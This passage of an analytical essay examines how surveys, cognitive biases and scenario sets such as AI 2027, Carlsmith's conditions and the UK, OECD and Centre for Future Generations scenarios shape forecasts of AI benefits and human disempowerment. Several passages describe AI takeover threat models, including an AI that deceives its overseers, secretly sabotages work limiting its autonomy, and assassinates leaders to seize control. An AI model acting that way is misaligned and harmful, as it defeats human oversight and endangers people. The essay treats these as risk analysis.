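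One small piece of evidence suggests that the panel may underestimate the speed of progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted in April and May 2026 how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

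### How bad a catastrophe has to be

The catastrophe in the panel's question would kill roughly 800 million people at today's population. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a much lower threshold for catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They put the chance of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 risks if the world carried on as usual, and for five if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the danger.

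These experts look far more pessimistic than the LEAP panel, which gave a catastrophe by 2030 only a 1% chance even with rapid progress. Much of the gap must come from how catastrophe is defined. The panel's median forecast for a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, was 62% by 2050. The median chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031 was one in four. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031, more than ten times the panel's figure for the larger catastrophe.

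Even so, 16% for any such event seems low compared with more than 10% for each of 18 risks. The list of risks includes inequality and environmental harm, which could gradually cost $100 billion without any single event that people would blame on AI. Splitting the danger into 24 named risks may also have raised the estimates.

Surveys that cover only harms can also make experts seem gloomier than they are. LEAP panelists gave a 10% chance of mass death in one survey, and the same panelists predicted much longer lives in the next. The Forecasting Research Institute told readers in its report on risks that the later forecasts would offer a counterpoint.

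Mass death also differs from human disempowerment, because the survivors might keep control of their future. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of people working in national security, comes closer to disempowerment by asking about AI that operates beyond human control "with no way to regain it". A third of respondents expected this within 10 years, and 78% counted cybersecurity among the top areas where AI could help national defence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 11% held both views, though better cybersecurity is a much narrower benefit than the one in the running example.

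### Members of the public who see both

News reports often sum up public opinion with a question that allows only one answer. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. The 64% may include optimists who expect AI to cure diseases but want more time to make it safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI, worried about jobs, and in favour of slowing development without stopping it.

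People in the AP-NORC poll rated several goals for the government separately, so they could call more than one important. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. These shares add up to about 130%, so at least about 30% of people must have rated both goals that highly.

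Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 Americans in October 2025 to rate AI's risks and benefits for society on separate five-point scales. They do not report how many people gave high ratings to both, but their figures limit the answer:

| Rating for society | Risky | Beneficial | Both, at least | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
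| "Somewhat" or higher | 85.6% | 75.0% | 60.6% | 75.0% |
| Top two points only | 48.6% | 25.5% | 0% | 25.5% |

Most Americans therefore see AI as at least somewhat risky and at least somewhat beneficial, even though people who see more risk tend to see less benefit. For large benefits and serious harms, the more relevant figure is in the lower row, where the share who see both could be anywhere from zero to a quarter of the population. "Somewhat beneficial" was by far the most common rating of benefits, at almost 50%, and it may have attracted people who had no strong opinion.

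Some researchers have estimated how many people see both high risks and high benefits by using statistical methods to group people with similar answers. *Whose AI?*, based on a survey of 2,700 Americans, found five groups, including an "ambivalent" one that saw a lot of both. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a more recent study by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists were ambivalent, about twice the 21% who were plainly positive. Among the public, 21% were ambivalent and 4% were plainly positive. The exact shares depend on how the method draws the groups.

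People in the ambivalent group, who call AI both very risky and very beneficial, may expect both harm and benefit, or may be unsure which will come, since a risk is only a chance of harm. Agreement with statements about what AI *will* do is clearer evidence that someone expects both. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones, so at least 21% of Americans must have agreed with both.

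LEAP's experts gave a similar answer in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about the next 20 years in the United States. About 73% said that AI would make people better at solving problems, and 68% said that it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. If the same experts answered both questions, at least 41% expected both changes, compared with at least 15% of the public. When asked about AI's overall impact, 57.5% of the experts answered "somewhat positive" or "very positive", but that figure doesn't show how many expected both good and bad changes. These changes are mild, however, and someone who expects both could still believe that losing control of the future would rule out prosperity.

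## How lists and stories distort the probabilities of futures

The way someone describes a future can change how probable it seems, even when the description adds no new information. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10% from a loss of control over AI but only 5% from AI advances in general. Psychologists found this pattern decades earlier in forecasts of floods and diplomatic crises.

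### Why a detailed story feels likelier

A flood caused by an earthquake is still a flood, so it can't be more probable than a flood from any cause. People who judge it more probable commit what psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

The best-known example comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Participants read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. A large majority thought it more probable that Linda was both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The description makes Linda resemble a feminist, and people seem to have judged probability by that resemblance. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the two statements correctly.

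Forecasts go wrong in a similar way. In April 1982, a group of 245 students estimated the chances of events in 1983. Half of them put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2% on average. The other half put the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1% on average. Professional forecasters did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14%. A second group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high.

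*Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that each group saw only one of the statements, so the first group had no reason to take "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". The post then asks readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of how likely the cause and effect are to occur together. In one of their problems, 58% of 115 students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the age belonged to a second, unrelated man. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, goes further and argues that people struggle to use a probability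 at all without a causal story. For example, people judging whether a blue taxi caused an accident often ignore that 90% of the town's taxis are blue, but they use a 90% figure if they hear that the blue company causes most accidents because it hires bad drivers.

These experiments show that the two groups' estimates conflict, but not which group was wrong. Students who had not thought of earthquakes may have set the chance of a flood too low. Likewise, the researchers who read about losing control of AI might have had the better estimate, in which case the 5% should rise. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using scenarios as the main way to judge probability.

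### Chains of steps and separate paths

Suppose a future requires six steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole chain is 0.8 multiplied by itself six times:

0.8⁶ = 0.26

If a chain has six steps, and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole chain has only a 26% chance. This result is very sensitive to the figure for each step. At 90% per step the chance is 53%, and at 70% it is 12%.

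Now take a future that could come about by any of five independent paths, each with a 5% chance. The chance that every path fails is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so:

P(at least one path) = 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

That is nearly as likely as the six-step story, although each path on its own looks remote.

People tend to overestimate the probability that every event in a chain will happen and underestimate the probability that at least one of several events will, as Bar-Hillel found in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). Participants could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. Most preferred to bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, which has a 48% chance. Yet most preferred the 50% bet to drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. Both times,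 most participants chose the bet they were less likely to win, but the difference in probability was so small that these bets show only the direction of the error, not its size.

Tversky and Kahneman's earlier article, *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), explains the choices by saying that people start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little. The same habit would make planners too confident that a project with many stages will succeed, and too relaxed about a nuclear reactor that can fail through any of its many parts. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, by Carlson and Yates, reports a more basic error, which is that people very often judge "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, though it can't be. Their answers looked as though they had averaged the two chances, and the error didn't come from misreading "or" as "one but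 not both".

The arithmetic also depends on how the parts are linked. The 26% needs no assumption of independence if each 80% already takes the earlier steps as given. If the 80% and 5% are overall probabilities, the possible range is wide for the chain and narrower for the paths:

| Parts | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six required steps at 80% each | 26% | 0% | 80% |
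| Five separate paths at 5% each | 23% | 5% | 25% |

If six steps are each 80% likely and all happen in the same worlds, the probability of the whole chain is 80%. If five paths are each 5% likely, the probability that at least one occurs is 25% when no two ever happen together and 5% when they always do. A common cause that makes the parts tend to occur together therefore raises the probability of a chain and lowers the probability that at least one path occurs.

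### One detailed story about AI

*AI 2027* is deliberately far more detailed than the scenarios in the experiments. It describes claims about the future as frustratingly vague and tries to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, although this means showing only "one of many possible futures". It argues that writing out a full scenario would reveal questions and connections that had been missed, and that specific predictions would let people check years later who had been right. It compares the exercise to the US military's practice of gaming out a conflict over Taiwan.

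The *AI 2027* team wrote their scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario, and on comments from more than 100 people. The race ending came first, and they say they had not been trying to reach it. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful result from roughly the same premises. They also planned to give prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

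Both endings follow the same story up to the committee's vote, so neither covers the worlds that depart from it earlier. A reader could easily mistake them for the only two ways that AI might turn out. If the shared part of the story had the 26% probability of the six-step chain (a figure chosen only for illustration), the probabilities of the two endings would add up to 26%. The vivid date causes a similar confusion, which the team later tried to prevent by noting that 2027 was their most likely year, not their median.

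The story's many details are very unlikely to all come true. This is a good objection to expecting the whole story, but a weak one to believing its main claims, because disproving a detail rules out only the futures that depend on it. Even if China never steals the leading company's model, for example, AI systems could still take over AI research and escape human control.

People can also test a story by dividing it into questions they can score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed 421 people's forecasts for 2025, from a survey that tracked something like the "AI 2027 worldview". The median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. Forecasters did worse on AI's effects in the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the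 actual figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected this later, so accurate forecasts for one year are weak evidence about which long-run story is right.

### Carlsmith's six conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies the arithmetic of chains to AI catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a probability to each of six conditions, which would all have to hold by 2070:

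1. People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use these systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion.
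5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith's fifth condition, that humans are disempowered, can hold without the sixth, that their disempowerment is a catastrophe. He is concerned with AI systems taking power from humans, and doesn't assume that humans should always keep it.

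Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5% in 2021 and had risen above 10% by May 2022. If the six probabilities he multiplied were equal, each would have to be 61% to give 5%, and 68% to give 10%. Raising each by seven points therefore doubles the result, and few people could defend or attack a shift that small with any confidence.

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying them is correct. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the conditions without these assumptions, so multiplying their probabilities could give the wrong answer. It says that the leading arguments for the third and fourth conditions both rely on the idea that power is useful for many goals. Suppose this idea has a 50% chance of being right, and that each condition has a 90% chance if it is right and 30% if it is wrong (invented figures). Each condition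 then has a 60% chance overall, and multiplying gives 36%. The correct chance of both is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.3², or 45%, provided nothing else links them.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares argues that dividing the argument into so many steps makes the estimated probability too low, because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities and so each extra step lowers the total. Someone who answers 50% at every step gets 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six. Soares calls this the "multi-stage fallacy", and adds that if the first few stages come true as predicted, the reasoning behind the list was probably sound, so the later stages should become much more likely. For a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

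Carlsmith replies that some arguments do have many separate steps. A prediction that someone will win the lottery, then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, should get a very low probability. The task is to split an argument into its natural steps and make any common cause a separate step. Carlsmith thinks the argument for AI risk needs at least three claims: that advanced AI arrives, that making it safe is hard, and that humanity fails.

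The number of steps can't explain most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%, because Carlsmith's three-step version also came to about 5%. Carlsmith may have chosen those three probabilities to match the longer version, but he and Soares still disagree about the claims themselves. For example, Soares gave a 95% probability to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive.

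A better point in Soares's favour is that survival may also need several things to go right. Lifland similarly complains in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If someone gave a 50% chance to each of six conditions for catastrophe and each of three conditions for survival, then multiplied, they would put catastrophe at 1.6% and survival at 12.5%, although the two should add up to 100%.

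Multiplying the conditions on a list gives the probability of only one kind of route to an outcome, and the missing 86% belongs to the routes that neither list covers. As Carlsmith notes, humanity could survive without meeting every condition on a list like Soares's, perhaps because safety turns out to be easy. Catastrophe could also happen without all six of Carlsmith's conditions, for instance if someone released a dangerous system by accident. The Alignment Newsletter therefore describes Carlsmith's 5% as a lower bound, to which Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points. Rohin Shah, who wrote that summary, reached about 4% with his own figures.

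### Sotala's separate routes

Kaj Sotala writes in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) that most discussion of AI risk concerns a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He agrees with critics that this story has many burdensome details. But other routes could also end badly, and disproving one does not rule out the others.

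An AI could be dangerous without being better than humans at everything, if it were skilled enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. It might not need to escape, because its owners could release it to keep up with competitors, or follow its advice so faithfully that it was in control while still officially confined. In one of Sotala's four example scenarios, companies and governments hand over one function after another to AI systems that are "really good at giving us nice stuff", until the systems make all the decisions. This scenario resembles gradual disempowerment and combines benefits with a loss of control. In another, several weak AI systems attack early, each trying to act before a stronger rival does. They do terrible damage before people contain them, but humanity keeps control.

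The routes can overlap, so adding their probabilities overstates the chance that at least one occurs. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that an AI that had gradually gained power could later find a way to make itself much more capable. The routes also share requirements. Suppose five routes have a 5% chance each, but all of them require AI systems to have harmful goals, which has a 25% chance. Each route then has a 20% chance if the goals are harmful. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 17%, compared with 23% if they were fully independent.

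A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* objected that Sotala had left out many things that must also be true. This is a fair criticism of any single route, since each requires several steps. It doesn't defeat the argument for counting several routes, because the chance that at least one of them happens can still be much higher than the chance of the likeliest one. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the general case, in which a disaster happens if two conditions both hold or if a third holds alone. Carlsmith's figure could be one entry on a list like Sotala's.

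### Splitting a possibility into parts

Listing the routes to an outcome can correct the tendency to underestimate separate paths, but it can also push the estimate too high. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. Describing a possibility as a list of parts makes it seem more likely, and describing its alternative this way makes it seem less likely. When people judge each part separately, the probabilities they give the parts often add up to more than the probability they give the whole.

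People with practical experience make this mistake too. Men who had planned searches for missing people read about a fictional lost person and estimated the chance that the person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways to leave the area gave higher estimates than those who first considered ways the person might still be inside it. Most of them also gave the separate scenarios probabilities that added up to more than their estimate for the whole.

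A forecaster could shift an estimate of human disempowerment in either direction by choosing which possibilities to list. Listing takeover by force, gradual loss of influence and dependence on AI advice would probably raise it. Listing ways people might keep control, such as an international treaty or a slowdown in AI progress, would probably lower it.

More detail sometimes lowers people's probability estimates instead of raising them. Students judged death from natural causes less likely when the description included improbable causes. If the same holds for AI, a list that begins with microscopic machines in everyone's bloodstream, one of Soares's examples, might make readers less worried about AI in general.

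One check is to estimate the probability of both the whole and its parts. If the parts cover every case and no two can occur together, their probabilities must add up to that of the whole. If they can overlap, as Sotala's routes can, the whole must be at least as likely as the most likely part, and its probability can't exceed the sum of theirs. Estimates that break these limits need revising, though the limits don't show whether the estimate for the whole is too low or those for the parts are too high.

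### The pull towards equal shares

A list of options can distort forecasts even when everyone agrees that exactly one will happen. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by giving every option the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The probability they give an option therefore depends on how many others are on the list, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found this effect in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

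A question's wording can imply the list of possibilities. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, and "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. In 2003 experiments with such pairs of questions, 49% of people who read the second kind of wording gave exactly the equal share for the longer list (one in seven in this example), compared with 19% of those who read the first kind. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. Most of the results held up, though the effects were smaller. The study in which people chose between real bets did not clearly replicate, so the evidence is stronger for estimates than for decisions.

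*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models these answers as a mixture of what people believe and an equal share. In simplified form, with n options and a weight w between 0 and 1:

answer = w × belief + (1 − w) × 1/n

If someone's knowledge supports a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI, and w is 0.7 (again an invented value), they will answer 22% to a yes-or-no question, where the equal share is 50%. They will answer 13% when the question lists five outcomes, because the equal share is then 20%.

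People's tendency to spread probability evenly across the options they are given could partly explain why AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a higher mean probability to extinction or severe disempowerment, when asked about it separately, than to "extremely bad" as one of five outcomes. With three options, such as the LEAP panel's slow, moderate and rapid progress, this tendency would pull each answer towards 33%. In Fox and Clemen's studies, the pull was strongest when people knew least about the subject, and people know little about AI's long-run effects.

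### A branching map of AI futures

Fernando Borretti's *Possible Futures* (November 2026) covers many more possibilities than a single story. It maps the future with six questions that lead to ten end states. The questions include whether artificial superintelligence (ASI) will arrive, whether people will succeed in giving it the values they intend, and how many such systems there will be. Two branches end before the question about ASI, one in a catastrophe through misuse and the other in an agreement to stop development.

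A map like this makes it harder to forget a possibility, but its layout can affect the probabilities people assign. The table shows two ways someone with no opinion could divide 100%, either equally among the end states or equally among the branches at each fork.

| End state | What happens | Equal shares of the ten | Equal shares at each fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse Doom | AI ends the world by following orders | 10% | 33.3% |
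| Butlerian Jihad | People stop the development of ASI | 10% | 33.3% |
| Enduring Complementarity | AI still needs human workers | 10% | 8.3% |
| Permanent Underclass | AI short of ASI takes almost all jobs | 10% | 8.3% |
| Classic Doom | ASI with its own goals destroys humanity | 10% | 4.2% |
| Orion's Arm | ASI with its own goals leaves people alone | 10% | 4.2% |
| The Singleton | One ASI with the intended values rules everyone | 10% | 4.2% |
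| World State, Power Concentration and MAD World | One, a few or many ASIs follow their operators' wishes | 10% each | 1.4% each |

The two states with "Doom" in their names get 20% by the first method and 37.5% by the second. The difference comes entirely from the choice of method, and neither method reflects any evidence about AI. Moving misuse to a later fork would change the second figure again.

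The map also makes compatible outcomes look mutually exclusive. On the map, Permanent Underclass is possible only without ASI, but an ASI that took over the world for its operator could also take everyone's job. If a prediction market offered the ten states as exclusive options, someone who expected both outcomes would have to bet on World State, and the market price would not reflect their expectation of mass unemployment. Some states can also follow others. Borretti says that an agreement to stop development might fail, which would return the world to the start of the map, and that the Singleton's values might drift over millions of years.

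An end state's name doesn't show whether life in it is good. Borretti's Permanent Underclass may have material abundance, with most of the gains going to people who own scarce assets. The Singleton might do nothing except prevent other dangerous AI, or it might decide that insects deserve the planet more than people do. Someone who gives the Singleton a 10% probability has therefore not said whether they expect large benefits, but if its rule is permanent, they have put at least 10% on human disempowerment. Separate yes-or-no questions about benefits, control and jobs would let them record all three beliefs about the same world.

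## How sets of AI scenarios are built

Borretti's map tries to sort every AI future into one of ten end states. Scenario planners usually write only a few contrasting futures and ask how a plan would fare in each. Their choice of futures determines whether readers see one that combines large benefits with human disempowerment.

### Scenario planning before AI

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made scenarios a planning tool in the 1950s. He used them to think through how a nuclear war might start and escalate, which had almost no past cases to learn from. The oil company Shell took up the method around 1970. Its planners, led by Pierre Wack, wrote scenarios in which oil-producing countries held back supply and the price jumped, and showed them to managers before the 1973 oil crisis. In *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), Wack credited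 the exercise with preparing Shell for the shock, though he was assessing his own project.

Wack separated uncertain events from those already on their way. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood will reach the plains downstream within days. Planners who write about AI also set aside what they expect in almost any future, such as more capable models, and then build their scenarios from what remains uncertain.

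### Crossing two uncertainties

The simplest procedure starts with two critical uncertainties, which are very important factors whose course is unknown. Planners describe two extremes for each, combine them in a grid, and write a story for each of the four boxes. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) takes this approach, with advances in AI and trends in talent as its two uncertainties. In a simplified version, these would be whether AI advances quickly or slowly and whether workers have the skills to use it.

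A grid makes planners write about combinations they might otherwise skip. If they crossed "large benefits or not" with "disempowerment or not", they would have to describe a world with both, which they could leave out if they arranged futures along a single line from good to bad. But planners usually cross causes, such as the speed of AI progress, because they want to explore the outcomes. A grid of causes doesn't guarantee that any of the four stories will combine large benefits with disempowerment.

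A grid built on two factors also leaves a lot out. If it covers only AI progress and workers' skills, the writers have to decide for themselves how the United States and China get along in each box. And the four boxes look equally important even when the factors are linked. If fast progress nearly always left workers unprepared, a future with both fast progress and prepared workers would be very unlikely.

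### Combining many factors

Morphological analysis, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, can handle more factors. Planners list the possible values of each factor, form every combination, and remove the incoherent ones. With two values per factor, n factors give 2ⁿ combinations, so five factors give 32 and nine give 512.

Planners can remove many combinations at once by looking for pairs of values that don't fit together. Each such pair appears in a quarter of all combinations. The number of pairs to check is:

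4 × n(n − 1)/2 = 2n(n − 1)

For nine factors with two possible outcomes each, checking outcomes in pairs takes 144 checks, while checking every full combination takes 512. For five factors, checking pairs saves no work, because there are 40 pairs and only 32 full combinations. However, it still makes planners give a reason for each removal.

Checking pairs can miss a contradiction that involves three values. For example, any two of the claims "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Cat" and "Cat is taller than Ann" can be true together, but all three can't.

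### The UK government's scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) combined morphological analysis with workshops and reviews involving more than 70 experts. The office, which advises the government on science, worked in four steps:

1. It listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: what AI can do, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate.
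2. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030. For capability, one extreme was gradual improvement under human oversight, and the other was an early form of artificial general intelligence that improves itself and sets its own goals.
3. It combined the extremes, which gave 32 possibilities, and tested every outcome against every other. Removing the implausible combinations left 13.
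4. Experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough, and the office developed these into full stories.

The office called its two-ended scales unrealistic, but it needed them to reach a manageable number of futures, and it restored the missing detail when it wrote the stories. The experts' vote matters more for interpreting the result, because a future can win votes for being interesting even if it is less likely than one that lost. The final five are therefore not necessarily the most likely, and readers should not assume that each has a 20% chance.

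In June 2026, the office published a new set to keep up with changes in AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separates job losses from the use of AI, which makes six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5. That allows 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations of scores, of which the office describes five:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
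|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories, in which AI by 2030 outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks (1), matches most humans at most of them (3), or outperforms experts at nearly all of them (5). A high score can describe a bad outcome, since a 5 for job displacement means AI replaces large numbers of workers.

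The slower trajectories have two scenarios each, which shows that the same technology can lead to quite different societies. In Augmented Growth, AI mostly helps people do their jobs, whereas in Transformation Economy it mostly replaces them. The fastest trajectory has only one, Take-Off, in which AI is least secure. The office doesn't claim to cover every combination, but someone who reads only these five scenarios could easily conclude that AI can't be secure if it progresses very rapidly.

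### Growth and danger in "Take-Off"

In Take-Off, AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. AI speeds up its own development, decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs happen within years, and the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom. Unemployment also rises above recession levels. Only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs, and a growing share of the gains goes to people who own assets.

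During training, the leading AI system has picked up goals that lead it to resist human control. The people responsible for it dismiss safety concerns, partly because the United States is racing China and partly because the system deceives them. They give it control of critical systems, where it secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. Humans still formally approve major decisions, but they almost always accept its recommendations, which they struggle to understand.

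This scenario combines large gains with a severe danger, but it may not include both outcomes from the running example. Scientific advances could improve most people's health, but much of the new income goes to a minority. The main story also ends in 2030, too early to tell whether humans have permanently lost control. In its outlook to 2040, the office says that the AI might take extreme measures to gain power, and that in the most extreme case this could threaten humanity's existence.

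Transformation Economy has a similar combination without AI systems that work against people. Health care improves and AI is generally safe, but people overrule it less and less. The office expects that after 2030 "humans will likely become increasingly disempowered" even if the systems remain secure. This resembles the gradual disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### What the UK's design choices gain and lose

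The office says its scenarios are not mutually exclusive. It expects the real future to contain elements of each, or to move from one to another. This discourages readers from picking one scenario and forgetting the rest, and it allows for mixtures, such as a future with the powerful open models of Open Frontier and the job losses of Transformation Economy.

But the declaration is only partly true. Slow Burn and Take-Off exclude each other as descriptions of 2030, because AI can't outperform humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks and also outperform experts at virtually all of them. Their other elements can mix, and Take-Off could still follow Slow Burn if a slowdown ended in a breakthrough. If the scenarios blend, though, it may be hard to say in 2030 which of them came true, and so whether the set was any good.

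Another choice was to assume no new policy from the UK government. This makes the scenarios easier to use for testing policies, because an official can add a proposed law to each scenario and ask what would change, without a similar law already being part of it.

The scenarios assume that the government does nothing before 2030, which the office itself called implausible. This assumption also made the first set gloomy. Most of the experts thought that avoiding the risks would require government action, so the office deliberately left out any largely favourable future. In 2026 it added a scenario called Augmented Growth, partly for balance. In that scenario, allies including the Five Eyes countries agree on safety standards for AI. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so it is hard to see how this could happen without any British policy.

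### The OECD's four speeds

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In these, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario includes ratings of AI on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects, and eight variants change the mix of abilities. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems reason well but are bad at learning anything new after training.

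The OECD team also projected the length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. In the accelerating scenario, each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months, the recent pace for software tasks. At a steady pace, eight doublings fit into 56 months. With the acceleration, 15 fit, so this small change in the assumed trend makes the tasks at the end 2⁷, or 128, times as long.

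The stalling scenario quickly went out of date. It assumed that AI would level off at software tasks that take about four hours, but the Government Office for Science reports that leading models had reached 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. Progress could still stall at a higher level, but the UK set has no scenario in which it stalls, since AI becomes substantially more capable even in Slow Burn.

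Hobbs and colleagues describe what AI can do and leave open whether the results are good or bad. Any of their four scenarios, except perhaps the first, could therefore include large benefits, disempowerment, both or neither. The OECD's *AI potential futures* discusses benefits and risks separately, and reports that experts think AI could bring revolutionary benefits while its risks grow. Separating AI's progress from its effects avoids suggesting that faster progress is simply better or worse, but policymakers have to work out for themselves what each speed would mean for people.

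### Five scenarios with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, completed *The future of AI* in 2025. It has five scenarios with two endings each, sorted by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. These two questions give four combinations, so at least two scenarios must share one. The think tank developed the scenarios through a longer process and uses the grid to help readers.

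The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question. It tried to choose factors that did not depend on one another. For instance, it dropped job loss because this would largely follow from how well AI can work on its own. The UK office instead gave job losses their own scale. Dropping the factor avoids counting the same cause twice, but makes it easier to overlook a world in which very capable AI leaves most jobs intact.

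Nine factors gave 512 combinations. The planners examined pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. They considered an AI arms race implausible unless AI could automate AI research. They said that powerful open models without large-scale misuse were not unlikely, but left that combination out because the misuse scenarios were more relevant to policymakers. A set of scenarios chosen this way can make the future look worse than the planners expect.

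Both endings of the centre's own "Take-off" scenario combine benefits with some loss of control, although their titles suggest a good ending and a bad one. In "The cognitive revolution", the world economy grows by more than 10% a year, most countries pay a universal basic income, and people are healthier than ever. But people also feel they are no longer in control, and the AI systems no longer act only in human interests. Humanity slows progress to decide what kind of future it wants, so it may still be able to steer.

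In the scenario "Loss of control", AI systems assassinate dozens of leaders in 2032, then build a single successor that takes over the world. Because some of the older systems cared about people, the successor spares areas that together are the size of North America. The people there live in comfort and perfect health, but they can't leave. Birth rates collapse, and by 2196 only 220 million people remain. Of all the scenarios in these sets, this is the clearest example of lasting disempowerment alongside high living standards, though only people in the spared areas live well. It resembles the flourishing Earth that Bales imagined, except that these people's lives have lost their purpose.

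### Everyday loss of control in the Canadian set

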